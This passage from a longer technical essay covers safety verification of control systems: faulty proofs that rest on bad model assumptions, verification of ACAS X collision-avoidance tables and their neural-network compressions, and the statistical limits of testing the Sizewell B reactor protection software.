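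Fulton and Platzer prove that the system never becomes unsafe, provided that one of the candidate models is accurate and that some action is always safe under every remaining candidate. If the real inflow is 0.17 m per minute, no candidate is accurate. The controller would detect this after one interval, but if the previous reading was 9.25 m, the level would already be at 10.1 m. The controller also can't use a candidate it has discarded if the supply pressure later changes to match it. In a driving example, Fulton and Platzer restore the full set of candidates when the car moves on to a new task.

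The second condition can fail when the candidate models require different actions. If one model of a grid requires disconnecting customers and another requires keeping them connected, no action is safe under both. Adding candidates makes it more likely that one is accurate, but also more likely that no action is safe under all of them.

Engineers can generate some of the candidates with Fulton and Platzer's programs, which change a model and its proof together, for example by adding a disturbance or making a stationary obstacle move. They tested their method in a simulation of adaptive cruise control where an unknown factor distorted the car's acceleration. It had no crashes in 1,000 training runs, while their earlier method, which lifts the restrictions after an alarm, had 204. The correct model was always among the candidates, so the result shows the benefit of including it, but not how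 often engineers would manage to do so.

### Faulty controllers with valid proofs

The proofs discussed so far used a reasonable model that differed from the plant. A model can also contain a mistake that allows an unsafe controller to be proven safe. *On proving that an unsafe controller is not proven safe* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a theorem prover accepted such a proof for a car that must stop before an obstacle.

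The model sets the obstacle's position in every control cycle. Since no controller can avoid an obstacle that appears directly in front of a moving car, Selvaraj and colleagues assumed that the obstacle is always far enough away for the car to stop by braking at 3 m/s². The faulty controller checks only that the car will not reach the obstacle during the next cycle.

Suppose a cycle lasts 1 s, the car is stationary and the obstacle is 1 m ahead. At its maximum acceleration of 2 m/s², the car would travel 1 m in one cycle, so the controller allows an acceleration of 1.8 m/s². At the end of the cycle, the car has moved 0.9 m and is travelling at 1.8 m/s. It needs 0.54 m to stop, but the obstacle is 0.1 m away.

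A real car would hit the obstacle. In the model, the car never hits anything because the assumption applies again at the start of each cycle and rules out any obstacle closer than 0.54 m. Here, the obstacle has to move at least 0.44 m further away to satisfy it.

The same mistake is possible with the tank. Mitsch and Platzer's rule limits the inflow to the remaining height divided by the time between readings. The rule prevents overflow when the controller follows it. But if an engineer wrote the same inequality into the plant model as a fact about the water supply, a controller that never shut the inlet would pass the proof.

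Selvaraj and colleagues add a condition that exposes the mistake. The proof relies on an invariant, a property that must stay true from one cycle to the next. Here the invariant was only that the car has not passed the obstacle. The new condition requires that the obstacle be free to stay where it is in every state the invariant allows. The state with the car at 0.9 m fails this test. A stronger invariant, that the car can still stop before the obstacle, passes it, but the faulty controller does not preserve this invariant, so the false proof fails. Selvaraj and colleagues also applied the condition to existing models of the European Train Control System.

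They describe a related mistake in which the assumptions are so strict that the safety controller never has to act. In their example, another assumption limits how far the car may travel in one cycle under its ordinary driving software. This is enough to prevent a collision in the model, so the proof would succeed with almost any safety controller. In the extreme case, the assumptions contradict each other, so the model allows no behaviour and every safety property is trivially true.

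The conditions detect only the mistakes they describe. An engineer still has to list the behaviours of the surroundings that the model must always allow, such as an obstacle staying still, and the theorem prover cannot add any that are missing. A run-time monitor based on the faulty car model would eventually detect the problem, since a stationary obstacle contradicts the model, but only when the car was 10 cm from the obstacle and travelling at 1.8 m/s.

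## Aircraft collision avoidance, where proofs at different levels gave different answers

A proof can rest on a sound model and still cover too little of the system. Airliners carry a device that tells the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. The newest generation, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), picks its instructions from a computer-optimised table, and researchers have compressed early versions of such tables into neural networks. Since 2015, several groups have tried to prove the safety of the table, the networks, or the networks together with the aircraft they steer. The networks had most of the properties that researchers checked, but aircraft that followed their instructions could still collide.

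The aircraft with the system is the ownship, and the other is the intruder. A near mid-air collision, or near collision for short, means they come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other. The safe set is every state outside that zone.

### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

The older system, TCAS, uses if-then rules. It extends both flight paths in straight lines, assumes that the pilot reacts after 5 seconds, and looks for a climb or descent that leaves enough room. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted a replacement because TCAS gave too many unnecessary alerts as traffic grew, and because changing any one rule could affect safety in ways that were hard to predict.

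ACAS X replaces the rules with a table of scores. The table comes from a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and assigns penalties to bad outcomes. In the version for airliners, the state consists of the altitude difference, the two vertical speeds, the time until the aircraft are close horizontally, and the previous instruction. The model assumes that the intruder accelerates at random and the pilot responds after a random delay. A computer works backwards from the moment of closest approach, finding the best action for each state from the values of the states that can follow it.

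Suppose a near collision carries a penalty of 1,000 points and an instruction to the pilot, called an advisory, carries a penalty of 10. If the risk of a near collision is 2% with no advisory and 0.1% with a climb, the expected penalty is 20 with no advisory and 11 with a climb, so the system advises a climb. If the risk with no advisory is 0.5%, the expected penalty with no advisory is 5, which is less than the climb's 11, so the system issues none, although climbing would be safer. The designers accept this because pilots stop trusting a system that interrupts them too often.

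In flight, the computer interpolates between table entries and averages over the positions that are possible given the sensor readings. It also adds penalties that are not in the table, for example to discourage descents close to the ground.

ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, gives only vertical advisories. ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, can also order turns. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), the horizontal table for ACAS Xu takes up more than 2 GB even after engineers thinned it about 180-fold, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB. Researchers tried neural networks because the table needed too much memory.

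### Safe regions and 648 billion table entries

For *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked with the developers on run 13, a version of ACAS Xa. For each advisory, they worked out the region in which following the advisory is certain to prevent a near collision. They did not try to prove the whole table safe, because some encounters begin too late for any manoeuvre to help.

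When the advisory is to climb at 1,500 ft per minute or more, the model assumes that the pilot starts to comply within a given delay and accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more. The lowest compliant path combines the longest delay with the minimum acceleration and climb rate. The advisory is safe if the intruder stays more than 100 ft below this path whenever it is within 500 ft horizontally, because every other compliant path is higher. Jeannin and colleagues proved this with a theorem prover for any values of the delay and the accelerations. They then turned the condition into a formula that a computer can check quickly at each table entry.

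The theorem assumes that both aircraft fly straight when seen from above, that the intruder keeps a constant vertical speed, and that the ownship knows all positions and speeds exactly. It also assumes that the encounter begins in a safe region. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which reuses the proof to test a method for restructuring verified models, keeps this condition as an explicit premise.

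The comparison covered 648,591,384,375 combinations of positions, speeds and previous advisories. With a pilot delay of 3 seconds, about 15 billion of them, or 2.3%, were counterexamples, where the table's advisory failed the formula and another advisory would have passed. In one counterexample, the ownship is climbing at 50 ft per second towards an intruder that is 1,200 ft higher and descending at the same rate. They are 4,000 ft apart horizontally and closing at 180 ft per second, so they pass after about 22 seconds. If neither aircraft changes course, the ownship will pass about 1,000 ft above the intruder. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". If the pilot obeys immediately, the ownship levels off after gaining 155 ft, the intruder descends 1,111 ft, and they pass 66 ft apart.

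Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to a poor estimate of horizontal timing in the table, which the developers began improving. The developers independently found a very similar case in their own simulations.

The other 97.7% of the entries were not all proved safe, because that figure includes entries where no advisory passes the formula. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) count such entries separately for the 196 billion entries where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict", meaning no action is needed. With a 3-second delay and the same limit on the pilot's acceleration, about 15 billion of these were counterexamples and 12 billion had no provably safe advisory, which leaves roughly 86% proved safe. None of these percentages is a probability of collision, because the table has more entries where the danger is greater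 and the count gives each entry equal weight, however rarely aircraft get into that state.

The first formula was also too strict, because it required each advisory to be safe if the pilot followed it forever. ACAS X can change its advice every second. The 2016 paper therefore adds a second formula, which accepts an advisory if one later correction could still prevent a near collision. This reduced the billions of counterexamples to millions. How many millions depends on the assumed pilot:

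| Pilot begins to follow the first and second advisory after | Counterexamples if the pilot hardly accelerates beforehand | Counterexamples if the pilot may accelerate at up to half of gravity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s and 1 s | 266 million | 399 million |
| 1 s and 2 s | 100 million | 164 million |
| 3 s and 5 s | 39 million | 669 million |
| 5 s and 7 s | 32 million | 899 million |

In the last row, the number of counterexamples rises 28-fold with no change to ACAS X. In the right-hand column, the pilot can also exceed the advised acceleration by more, so two assumptions change together. A low count does not necessarily indicate safety, because a longer delay leaves fewer states with any safe advisory, and a state without one does not count as a counterexample.

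This comparison took eight days on 480 processor cores but covered only the table's entries. Jeannin and colleagues call it a thorough test rather than a verification, because the system is interpolating between entries most of the time.

The assumption that the intruder flies straight is the hardest to defend, since a pilot who sees another aircraft approaching will probably take evasive action. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, treat the encounter as a game in which the intruder may manoeuvre in the worst possible way within stated limits. They prove that the ownship can still avoid it from suitable starting states. The limits must be tight enough for the ownship to outmanoeuvre the intruder, because no strategy works against a strictly more agile aircraft.

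### Proofs about the networks alone

The best-known research prototype of ACAS Xu replaces the 2 GB table with 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 MB. Each network handles one combination of previous advisory and time until the aircraft are at similar altitudes. It takes five numbers (the distance, two angles and two speeds) and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, and a weak or strong turn left or right.

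Unlike a table, which has a finite number of entries, a network accepts infinitely many inputs, so running it on examples can't cover them all. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to check whole ranges of inputs. Each network contains 300 units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. If we knew which of the two each ReLU did, the network would be a set of linear equations, which computers can solve easily. But 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex leaves most of these choices open while it searches for an input that breaks the desired property, and splits the problem into two cases only when it gets stuck on a particular ReLU. Splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

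| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the network never answers "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all |
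| The advice is consistent in a particular region (four properties) | 1 each | Proved |
| With a large vertical separation, the network never orders a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| With a large vertical separation, after a weak left turn, the network orders only that turn or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

The failure in the last row was a real mistake, since the network's output differed from the table it was meant to copy, and the developers planned to retrain it. The 35 failures in the second row turned out to be acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so after a turn they may keep turning even when the intruder is far away. The property was wrong, which is another instance of the specification gap.

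Proofs like these have become much faster. Reluplex needed about four and a half days of computing for the first row alone. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three programs solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47. The competition also includes much larger networks for image recognition.

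Rounding remains a weak point. Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic, and Katz, Barrett and colleagues could not rule out that rounding errors had affected its answers. In 2026, the competition's organisers were still tightening their rules for counterexamples so close to the boundary that different software gives different results for them.

Other work estimates the probability that a network violates a property. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) computes upper and lower bounds on this probability for ACAS Xu networks. The bounds are only as realistic as the input distribution used to compute them, so they require knowledge of which encounters occur in practice.

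Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, go further and make the compressed system match its table at every entry. They run the network on the whole table and store the entries it gets wrong in a small list, which the computer consults first in flight. Their best networks got at least 97% of the entries right, and the combined system was far smaller than the table. The guarantee doesn't cover inputs that fall between entries. They worked with HCAS and VCAS, two simplified open-source systems whose tables are up to 10,000 times smaller than a full specification would require. Matching a table perfectly also reproduces its mistakes, so a network that copied run 13 exactly would have given the same "do not climb" advisory that led to a near collision.

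### Why good advice at each moment can still end in a collision

The proofs in the Reluplex table each concern a single output from a network. A controller could alternate between strong left and strong right turns every second. It would satisfy the property in the third row, because it would never output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead, but the turns would cancel out and the aircraft would fly almost straight into the intruder.

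To rule this out, a proof has to cover the closed loop, in which the network's advisory moves the aircraft and the new position becomes the network's next input, repeating until the encounter ends. Katz, Barrett and colleagues had suggested combining their method with the safe regions to establish whether the networks' advice prevents collisions.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop for the same 45 networks. Their reachability analysis works backwards from all near collisions, finding the states that could have led there one second earlier on the networks' advice. It repeats this step until no earlier states remain or it reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft (10 nautical miles) apart, outside the system's range. In the second case, an ordinary encounter can end in a near collision.

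Bak and Tran round positions, speeds and headings before the network receives them, to keep the number of cases finite. If the rounded system has an unsafe encounter, they replay it without rounding. If the near collision disappears, they round more finely and try again.

The test conditions were easy for the networks. The intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows every advisory immediately and exactly. Even so, the search usually found a near collision within a minute, and the replay confirmed it. In one case, a fast intruder comes into range and the network immediately issues a turn advisory, but the slow ownship still can't get out of the way. In another, the ownship is already moving away from the intruder's path when the advisory calls for a turn back towards it, causing a collision that would not have happened without the system.

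A third case seems to come from how the network receives its inputs. The angle to the intruder jumps from −180° to +180° when the intruder passes directly behind the ownship. The advice switches from weak left to strong right at that jump, a few seconds before the near collision. A proof about one side of the jump would not reveal the switch.

Bak and Tran then looked for conditions in which the system is safe. With the ownship at 1,000 to 1,200 ft per second, they proved the rounded system safe after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. Those speeds are higher than an airliner's cruising speed, so the proof applies to few real drones. At 964 ft per second, they again found a near collision in the unrounded system. In a separate comparison, with the ownship fixed at 200 ft per second and the intruder at 185, the rounded system was safe. So whether the same networks are safe depends on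 the range of speeds, and someone who had studied only the last case would have been reassured.

The proofs also check separation only once a second. If two aircraft approach head-on at 1,200 ft per second each, they cross the 1,000 ft width of the danger zone in about 0.4 seconds, so the whole crossing could fall between two checks. Bak and Tran point out that standard techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time.

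*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), connects the levels differently. It starts from a proof about the aircraft, like that of Jeannin and colleagues, and derives the exact property a network must have for the proof to carry over, so nobody has to guess which properties matter. A program then checks the network for that property. If the check succeeds, the closed loop is safe for an unlimited time. For networks that give vertical advisories, the check succeeded in some scenarios. In others, the program listed the regions where the network's advice was unsafe, including a reversal from climbing to descending.

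### How much the assumed aircraft matters

These closed-loop proofs depend on the plant model as much as the tank proof did. An aircraft flying at 200 ft per second that immediately begins a strong turn of 3° per second moves about 510 ft sideways from its original course in 10 seconds, just beyond the 500 ft limit. In the same 10 seconds, it moves only 260 ft if it turns at 1.5° per second, or 130 ft if it starts the strong turn 5 seconds late. A proof that assumes an instant response gives little assurance for an aircraft with a slow pilot or a delayed radio link.

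Researchers can include such effects, but they usually have to simplify or leave out something else. Bak and Tran describe an earlier study of HCAS whose method can handle sensor error, inexact turns and pilot delay. That study fixed the speeds of both aircraft and used smaller networks, and it still took 227 hours of processor time. Bak and Tran covered the full range of speeds but left out delay and sensor error.

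Bak and Tran's favourable assumptions include perfect sensors and an ownship that follows every advisory. This strengthens their negative result, since noise and slow pilots can't explain the networks' failures under those conditions. It also makes their positive result weaker, because a real aircraft could fail where the ideal one was safe.

### What the case for the certified system rests on

None of the network results is about equipment that regulators have approved. The ACAS Xa standards contain program code and a table of scores for manufacturers, and an FAA order sets out how to build compliant units. The 45 networks are an early research prototype for ACAS Xu, and HCAS and VCAS are simpler still. Jeannin and colleagues examined the real ACAS Xa, but in a development version that the designers later changed.

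Regulators could not have relied on the safe-region theorem alone. In the two-term bound, A would include perfect sensors and an intruder that never changes speed or direction. Hardly any real encounter meets these conditions exactly, so P(not A) is close to 1 and the bound is useless. Most departures from the assumptions are harmless, but the theorem can't show which ones are. It was useful to the developers for finding mistakes.

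The main argument for approval is statistical. It relies mainly on the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Katz, Moss and colleagues cite simulations in which TCAS cut the risk of collision about 8-fold (a risk ratio of about 0.12) when one aircraft had it, and about 62-fold (about 0.016) when both had it and their pilots obeyed. The pilots' obedience is important, as a 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, showed. Both aircraft had TCAS, but they collided after the pilots of one followed an air traffic controller's instruction that contradicted their advisory.

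A system with a low risk ratio can still cause collisions. Suppose 1,000 simulated encounters end in a near collision without the system. With it, 950 of these end safely, but 30 otherwise harmless encounters end in a near collision. The total is then 80, which gives an excellent risk ratio of 0.08, even though the system caused 30 of them. Bak and Tran criticise the measure for this reason, using the turn back into the intruder's path as their example.

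Engineers estimate the ratio by simulating many realistic encounters, each with and without the system. They generate the encounters with an encounter model, which is a statistical model of how aircraft behave near each other. The models for ACAS X came from nine months of radar recordings covering much of the continental United States. One part of each model draws the starting positions and speeds, preserving relationships such as the tendency of higher aircraft to fly faster. A second part determines how speeds and turns change from one moment to the next.

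The result depends on how often each kind of encounter appears. Suppose a system prevents 99% of near collisions in ordinary encounters but only half of those in which a fast aircraft overtakes a slow one. If overtaking accounts for 2% of the near collisions that would happen without the system, the risk ratio is 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.5, or about 0.02. If the true share is 20%, the ratio is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 0.11. Running more simulations with the 2% share makes the estimate of 0.02 more precise but doesn't correct the error in the share. The two-term bound accounts for this error in P(not B), the probability that the assumptions about the data are wrong.

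Simulations also miss rare failures. Bak and Tran repeatedly ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters with the network prototype, as many as its original evaluation had used. A batch averaged about 17 near collisions when the aircraft stayed at the same altitude, but 0.07 when their vertical separation was changing. In the second case, more than nine batches in ten would have found none, although the reverse search had found some. Engineers can sample dangerous encounters more often and correct for this afterwards, but the correction again uses the encounter model's probabilities.

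The developers of ACAS X checked their models against real flights. They flew 279 scripted encounters, too few to measure a small risk but enough to correct the simulators and reveal problems with alerts. ACAS Xa then flew on ordinary routes across the United States in a nine-month evaluation. But the developers also spent 15 months adjusting the system in response to simulation results. Any peculiarity of the encounter model could have influenced the design during that time, so later good results in the same model are weaker evidence than they seem.

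Encounter models also become less accurate as air traffic changes. The designers of TCAS assumed traffic densities that were reasonable in the 1990s, and the excess alerts came partly from traffic growing denser than that. Both TCAS and ACAS X broadcast every advisory they issue, so agencies can compare real encounters with the expected ones and correct the system. Passenger jets now have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, a rate nearly a hundred times lower than in 1970, though better radar and air traffic control also contributed to the drop.

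In January 2025 a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over Washington, the first mid-air collision involving a passenger jet anywhere in nine years. Katz, Moss and colleagues say that TCAS performed as intended, and they see the accident as a reason to finish ACAS Xr, the version of ACAS X for helicopters.

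## The Sizewell B reactor protection system and the limits of failure probabilities

A risk ratio is a relative measure, but nuclear regulators ask for an absolute figure, the probability that a protection system fails when it is needed. Sizewell B, on the east coast of England, was the first British reactor to rely mainly on a computer for protection, and its owner had to justify such a figure before starting it up. The reactor has generated electricity since February 1995, and its operator hopes to run it until 2055, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR, 2025). Assessors of the protection software had to decide how far code analysis and testing can support a small failure probability. Learned controllers raise the same problem, although the Sizewell B software uses no machine learning.

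### Two systems that can shut down the reactor

In an emergency, the protection system drops control rods into the core, which stops the chain reaction, and starts the equipment that removes the remaining heat. Engineers call the shutdown a trip. The logic is mostly simple. Several channels compare measurements such as coolant temperature with a threshold, and the reactor trips if enough channels detect that the threshold has been crossed.

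Welbourne, in *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power*, roughly calculates how reliable reactor protection must be. Many regulators want radioactive releases, taken together, to happen less than about once in a million years. Some faults, such as a loss of the water supply to the boilers, can happen up to ten times a year, so protection against them can be allowed to fail no more than about once in 10 million demands.

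A single system cannot support that claim, because people make mistakes in design, manufacture and operation that affect all its channels at once. Welbourne puts the lowest failure probability that can be claimed for a single system at between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. At Sizewell B, four channels of the computer system run identical software, so a programming error affects all four. Daly and Orme (1992), in *The reliability of the Sizewell `B´ reactor protection system*, confirm that failures shared between channels, rather than random breakdowns, limit the reliability the owner could claim.

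Sizewell B therefore has two protection systems, either of which can trip the reactor. The primary system is the computer, which has about 100,000 lines of code and a similar amount of configuration data. The secondary system uses hard-wired electronics and no software. Much of the public record about them comes from *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of an official study group that included an engineer from the owner, Nuclear Electric, and had help from two of the regulator's inspectors. The safety case required a probability of failure on demand of one in 1,000 for the primary system and one in 10,000 for the secondary. If the two fail independently, both fail on one demand in 10 million, which is the figure Welbourne gives.

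The secondary system does not cover every fault. A minister told Parliament in 1989 that it would protect against "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989). Leaving rarer faults to the primary system can be reasonable, since a fault that occurs once in 1,000 years and defeats that system one time in 1,000 leads to an accident once in a million years. But protection against those faults then depends entirely on the primary system's software. In 1992, the government's own safety advisers worried that the backup did not cover all possible faults, according to The Independent's *Doubts are voiced on Sizewell safety* (1992). The regulator asked Nuclear Electric to consider extending it as a "prudent" measure.

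### How the owner justified one failure in 1,000

*Software-based protection for Sizewell B* (Hunns and Wainwright, 1992), written by two inspectors at the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII), then the regulator, describes the NII's "special case procedure" for software. The NII developed it because its usual methods could not assess software. The procedure requires several kinds of evidence, including recognised standards, a correct specification, independent checking and a programme of tests. Littlewood and colleagues report that in 1991 Hunns and Wainwright had set out the NII's view of what this evidence was worth. Software that fully met the procedure could support a failure probability of about one in 10,000, but a claim of one in 100,000 would have required a demonstration beyond the techniques of the day. Sizewell B needed only one in 1,000, which left a tenfold margin for doubt.

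Nuclear Electric put about as much effort into assessing the software as the supplier had put into developing it. Part of this effort was static analysis, which examines a program without running it. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes the work, which used a British toolset called MALPAS. Such tools convert the code into a mathematical form and can check whether each part computes what its specification requires. The analysis was retrospective, so the programmers had not written the code with it in mind. Littlewood and colleagues warn that translating a program for such tools takes a long time and can introduce errors, and that the tools of the 1990s were poor at analysing programs with tasks that run at the same time.

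Analysts read source code, but the reactor's computers run machine code that a compiler produces from it. A fault in the compiler could make the machine code wrong even if the source code is perfect. Nuclear Electric's engineers therefore compared the contents of the memory chips with the source code. This removes much of the doubt about whether the computers run the program that people analysed.

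Static analysis cannot show whether the assembled equipment works. Tooley and Stokes (1992), in *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]*, describe how Nuclear Electric planned to test a representative set of the hardware on a rig built by Rolls-Royce and Associates. Such a test feeds the equipment the changing signals its sensors would send during a fault and checks the response. The tests took about five minutes on average.

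None of this evidence gives a failure probability by itself. An analysis that finds no errors does not show how often any remaining errors will cause a failure. The figure of one in 1,000 was a judgement that the assessors and the regulator agreed on after considering the evidence as a whole.

The British Computer Society wrote to the NII that depending on every item in a program of 100,000 lines was "unsatisfactory", and that gaps remained in showing that the program matched its specification. Nuclear Electric's control manager answered that the safety case did not depend on the software working perfectly, according to *Doubts raised over safety at Sizewell* (Wilkie, 1993). His answer was reasonable, since the required figure allowed for some failures, but the society's concern about gaps was also a reason to doubt that figure.

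Some specialists wanted tests drawn at random, in the same proportions as real demands, because the failure probability can be calculated directly from the results. They wanted more confidence in the figure of one in 1,000 rather than a lower figure. Littlewood and colleagues found no objective principle for deciding whether the extra confidence was necessary. There is still no settled method for producing such figures. A research report for ONR, the NII's successor, found a lack of guidance on how to estimate software reliability for plant risk calculations.

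### How many tests a failure probability needs

A program that handles one input correctly may fail on another that is almost identical, whereas an engineer can usually assume that a bridge that holds 10 tonnes will also hold 9. Testers cannot try every input, because there are too many. For example, 50 sensors that each report one of 100 values can produce 100⁵⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, combinations. Testers therefore try a sample of inputs and draw a statistical conclusion.

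Let p be the probability that the system fails on a randomly chosen demand. If demands are independent, the probability that it survives n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 99% confidence that p is below one in 1,000, the testers need a test that a system with p = 0.001 would pass at most 1% of the time:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.01, so n ≥ ln 0.01 ÷ ln 0.999 = 4,602.9.

They need 4,603 demands without a failure. The table repeats the calculation for smaller probabilities, using Sizewell B's five minutes per test.

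| Claimed limit on failure probability | Failure-free demands for 99% confidence | Testing time on one rig |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 | 16 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,050 | 160 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 460,515 | 4.4 years |
| 1 in 10 million | about 46 million | 438 years |

The claim that Sizewell B needed could readily have been supported. At Darlington, in Canada, two computer systems protect each reactor, each with a claimed failure probability of about one in 10,000. Welbourne reports that engineers there demonstrated about 10,000 successful trips in response to randomly generated faults. On the same arithmetic, 10,000 successes support an upper limit on the failure probability of about one in 2,200, so the Darlington claim had to rest mostly on other evidence.

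### The model behind the tests

A protection system may face few real demands in its lifetime, so almost all the test demands have to come from a simulator. The 4,603 tests therefore depend on two models. One estimates what share of real demands each kind of fault causes, and the other estimates the temperatures and pressures that each fault would produce.

Suppose the software fails one time in 20 when a steam pipe breaks and never fails otherwise. If pipe breaks make up 1% of demands, its failure probability is 0.01 × 0.05, or one in 2,000, which meets the requirement. But if they actually make up 10%, the probability is one in 200, five times the limit. If testers assume the 1% share, the software has about a one in ten chance of passing 4,603 tests in a row. If they used the correct 10% share, they would almost certainly see a failure.

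Littlewood and colleagues think the possible demands on a reactor and their frequencies are well understood. That is plausible for common faults with a long operating record, but nobody has records of how often a once-in-1,000-years fault occurs. They also point out that many software failures happen in states the designers never planned for. The software that destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket came from Ariane 4, which had different flight conditions. A simulator built from the designers' list of possible faults will not generate a fault missing from that list.

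An error in the simulated physics can be worse, because it can affect every test of a particular fault. If the simulator makes the pressure fall too quickly after a leak, the software may pass every leak test but respond too late whenever a real leak occurs.

### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

In the early 1990s, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA applied this arithmetic to aviation's limit of one failure per billion hours. Showing with 99% confidence that a system meets the limit would take 4.6 billion hours without a failure, or about 525,000 years. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take 525 years.

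Butler and Finelli also examined two apparent shortcuts and found that neither avoids the long testing. The first is to fit a curve to the falling failure rate as programmers fix faults, and extrapolate it. Checking whether the curve still holds at very low rates takes as long as testing the program directly. The second is to have several teams write the program independently and let the versions vote. If three versions fail independently, two of them rarely fail together. But nobody can assume independence, and testing for such rare coincident failures takes as long as testing the combined system.

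Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by asking what an assessor should believe after a long run without failures. Suppose the assessor starts by treating every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n successes and no failures, the probability that the next m demands also succeed is

(n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1).

When m is about as large as n, this is one half, which agrees with Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb.

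Assessors can do better only if they begin with strong evidence from other sources, and feasible testing adds little to it. A program that fails once in 10 million hours is a hundred times worse than the aircraft standard allows, yet it has a 99.9% chance of surviving a 10,000-hour test. Passing the test therefore does little to distinguish it from a program that meets the standard. Littlewood and Strigini found that the other evidence people usually offer, such as a careful development process or a good record with similar products, could not justify such extreme confidence.

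These arguments concern what people can know before a system enters service. A program may well be good enough to run for a billion hours without failing. Littlewood and colleagues cite software that had run for years in hundreds of aircraft without a failure, but this evidence became available long after regulators had to decide whether to approve the software.

### When a test fails

If a test reveals a fault that is then fixed, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix achieved nothing than to discard the earlier results and start again from zero. Littlewood and Wright showed this in 1997, as *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains.

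Suppose a reactor has one demand a year for 60 years, and an assessor wants to be 99% sure that the software will handle all of them. By the formula above, the assessor needs 5,939 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the total rises to about 11,900. Even if the failure comes on the last of the 5,939 tests, reaching the new total takes more additional tests than starting again from zero would.

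The cautious rule makes sense because a fix changes the design and can introduce a new fault. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the only safe course in many cases is to treat a changed program as a new one. An operator who retrains a learned controller every month would then have to restart its test record each time.

### Letting earlier evidence count

Treating every failure probability as equally likely at the start ignores the results of the static analysis. A full Bayesian calculation could include them, but the assessor would have to say how likely every possible failure probability is, and few people have beliefs that detailed. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only one or two beliefs, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic prior distribution consistent with them.

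In an example from *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), an assessor is 70% confident that a reactor protection system contains no faults at all, and wants to claim a failure probability below one in 10,000. If the tests are independent, the worst case puts the other 30% on a failure probability only just above the limit, where tests are least likely to reveal it. After n tests without a failure, the confidence in the claim is at least

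0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9999ⁿ).

Initial confidence of 70% rises to 99% after about 37,500 tests. If better analysis had justified starting at 95%, about 16,500 tests would be enough. A proof can therefore replace some of the testing, but only to the extent that people have reason to trust it.

The method can also allow for doubts about the tests themselves. Suppose the assessor's 30% consists of two parts:

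- a 25% chance that the system has too high a failure probability and the tests are independent;
- a 5% chance that it has too high a failure probability and the tests are so alike that if one passes, they all pass.

A long run of successes practically eliminates the 25%, but the 5% remains, because in that case the tests would have passed anyway. More tests of the same kind therefore can never raise confidence above 0.70 ÷ 0.75, or about 93%. If the assessor is sure that the software has some fault, however rarely it matters, a very long run of successes can even reduce confidence, because it makes it seem more likely that the tests are all alike.

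*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) applies this reasoning to a nuclear protection system and concludes that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. The figure of 4,603 tests for Sizewell B's target also depends on the tests being independent. If the simulator produced them by slightly varying 50 basic scenarios, they could provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent tests.

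### A complex system with a possibly perfect backup

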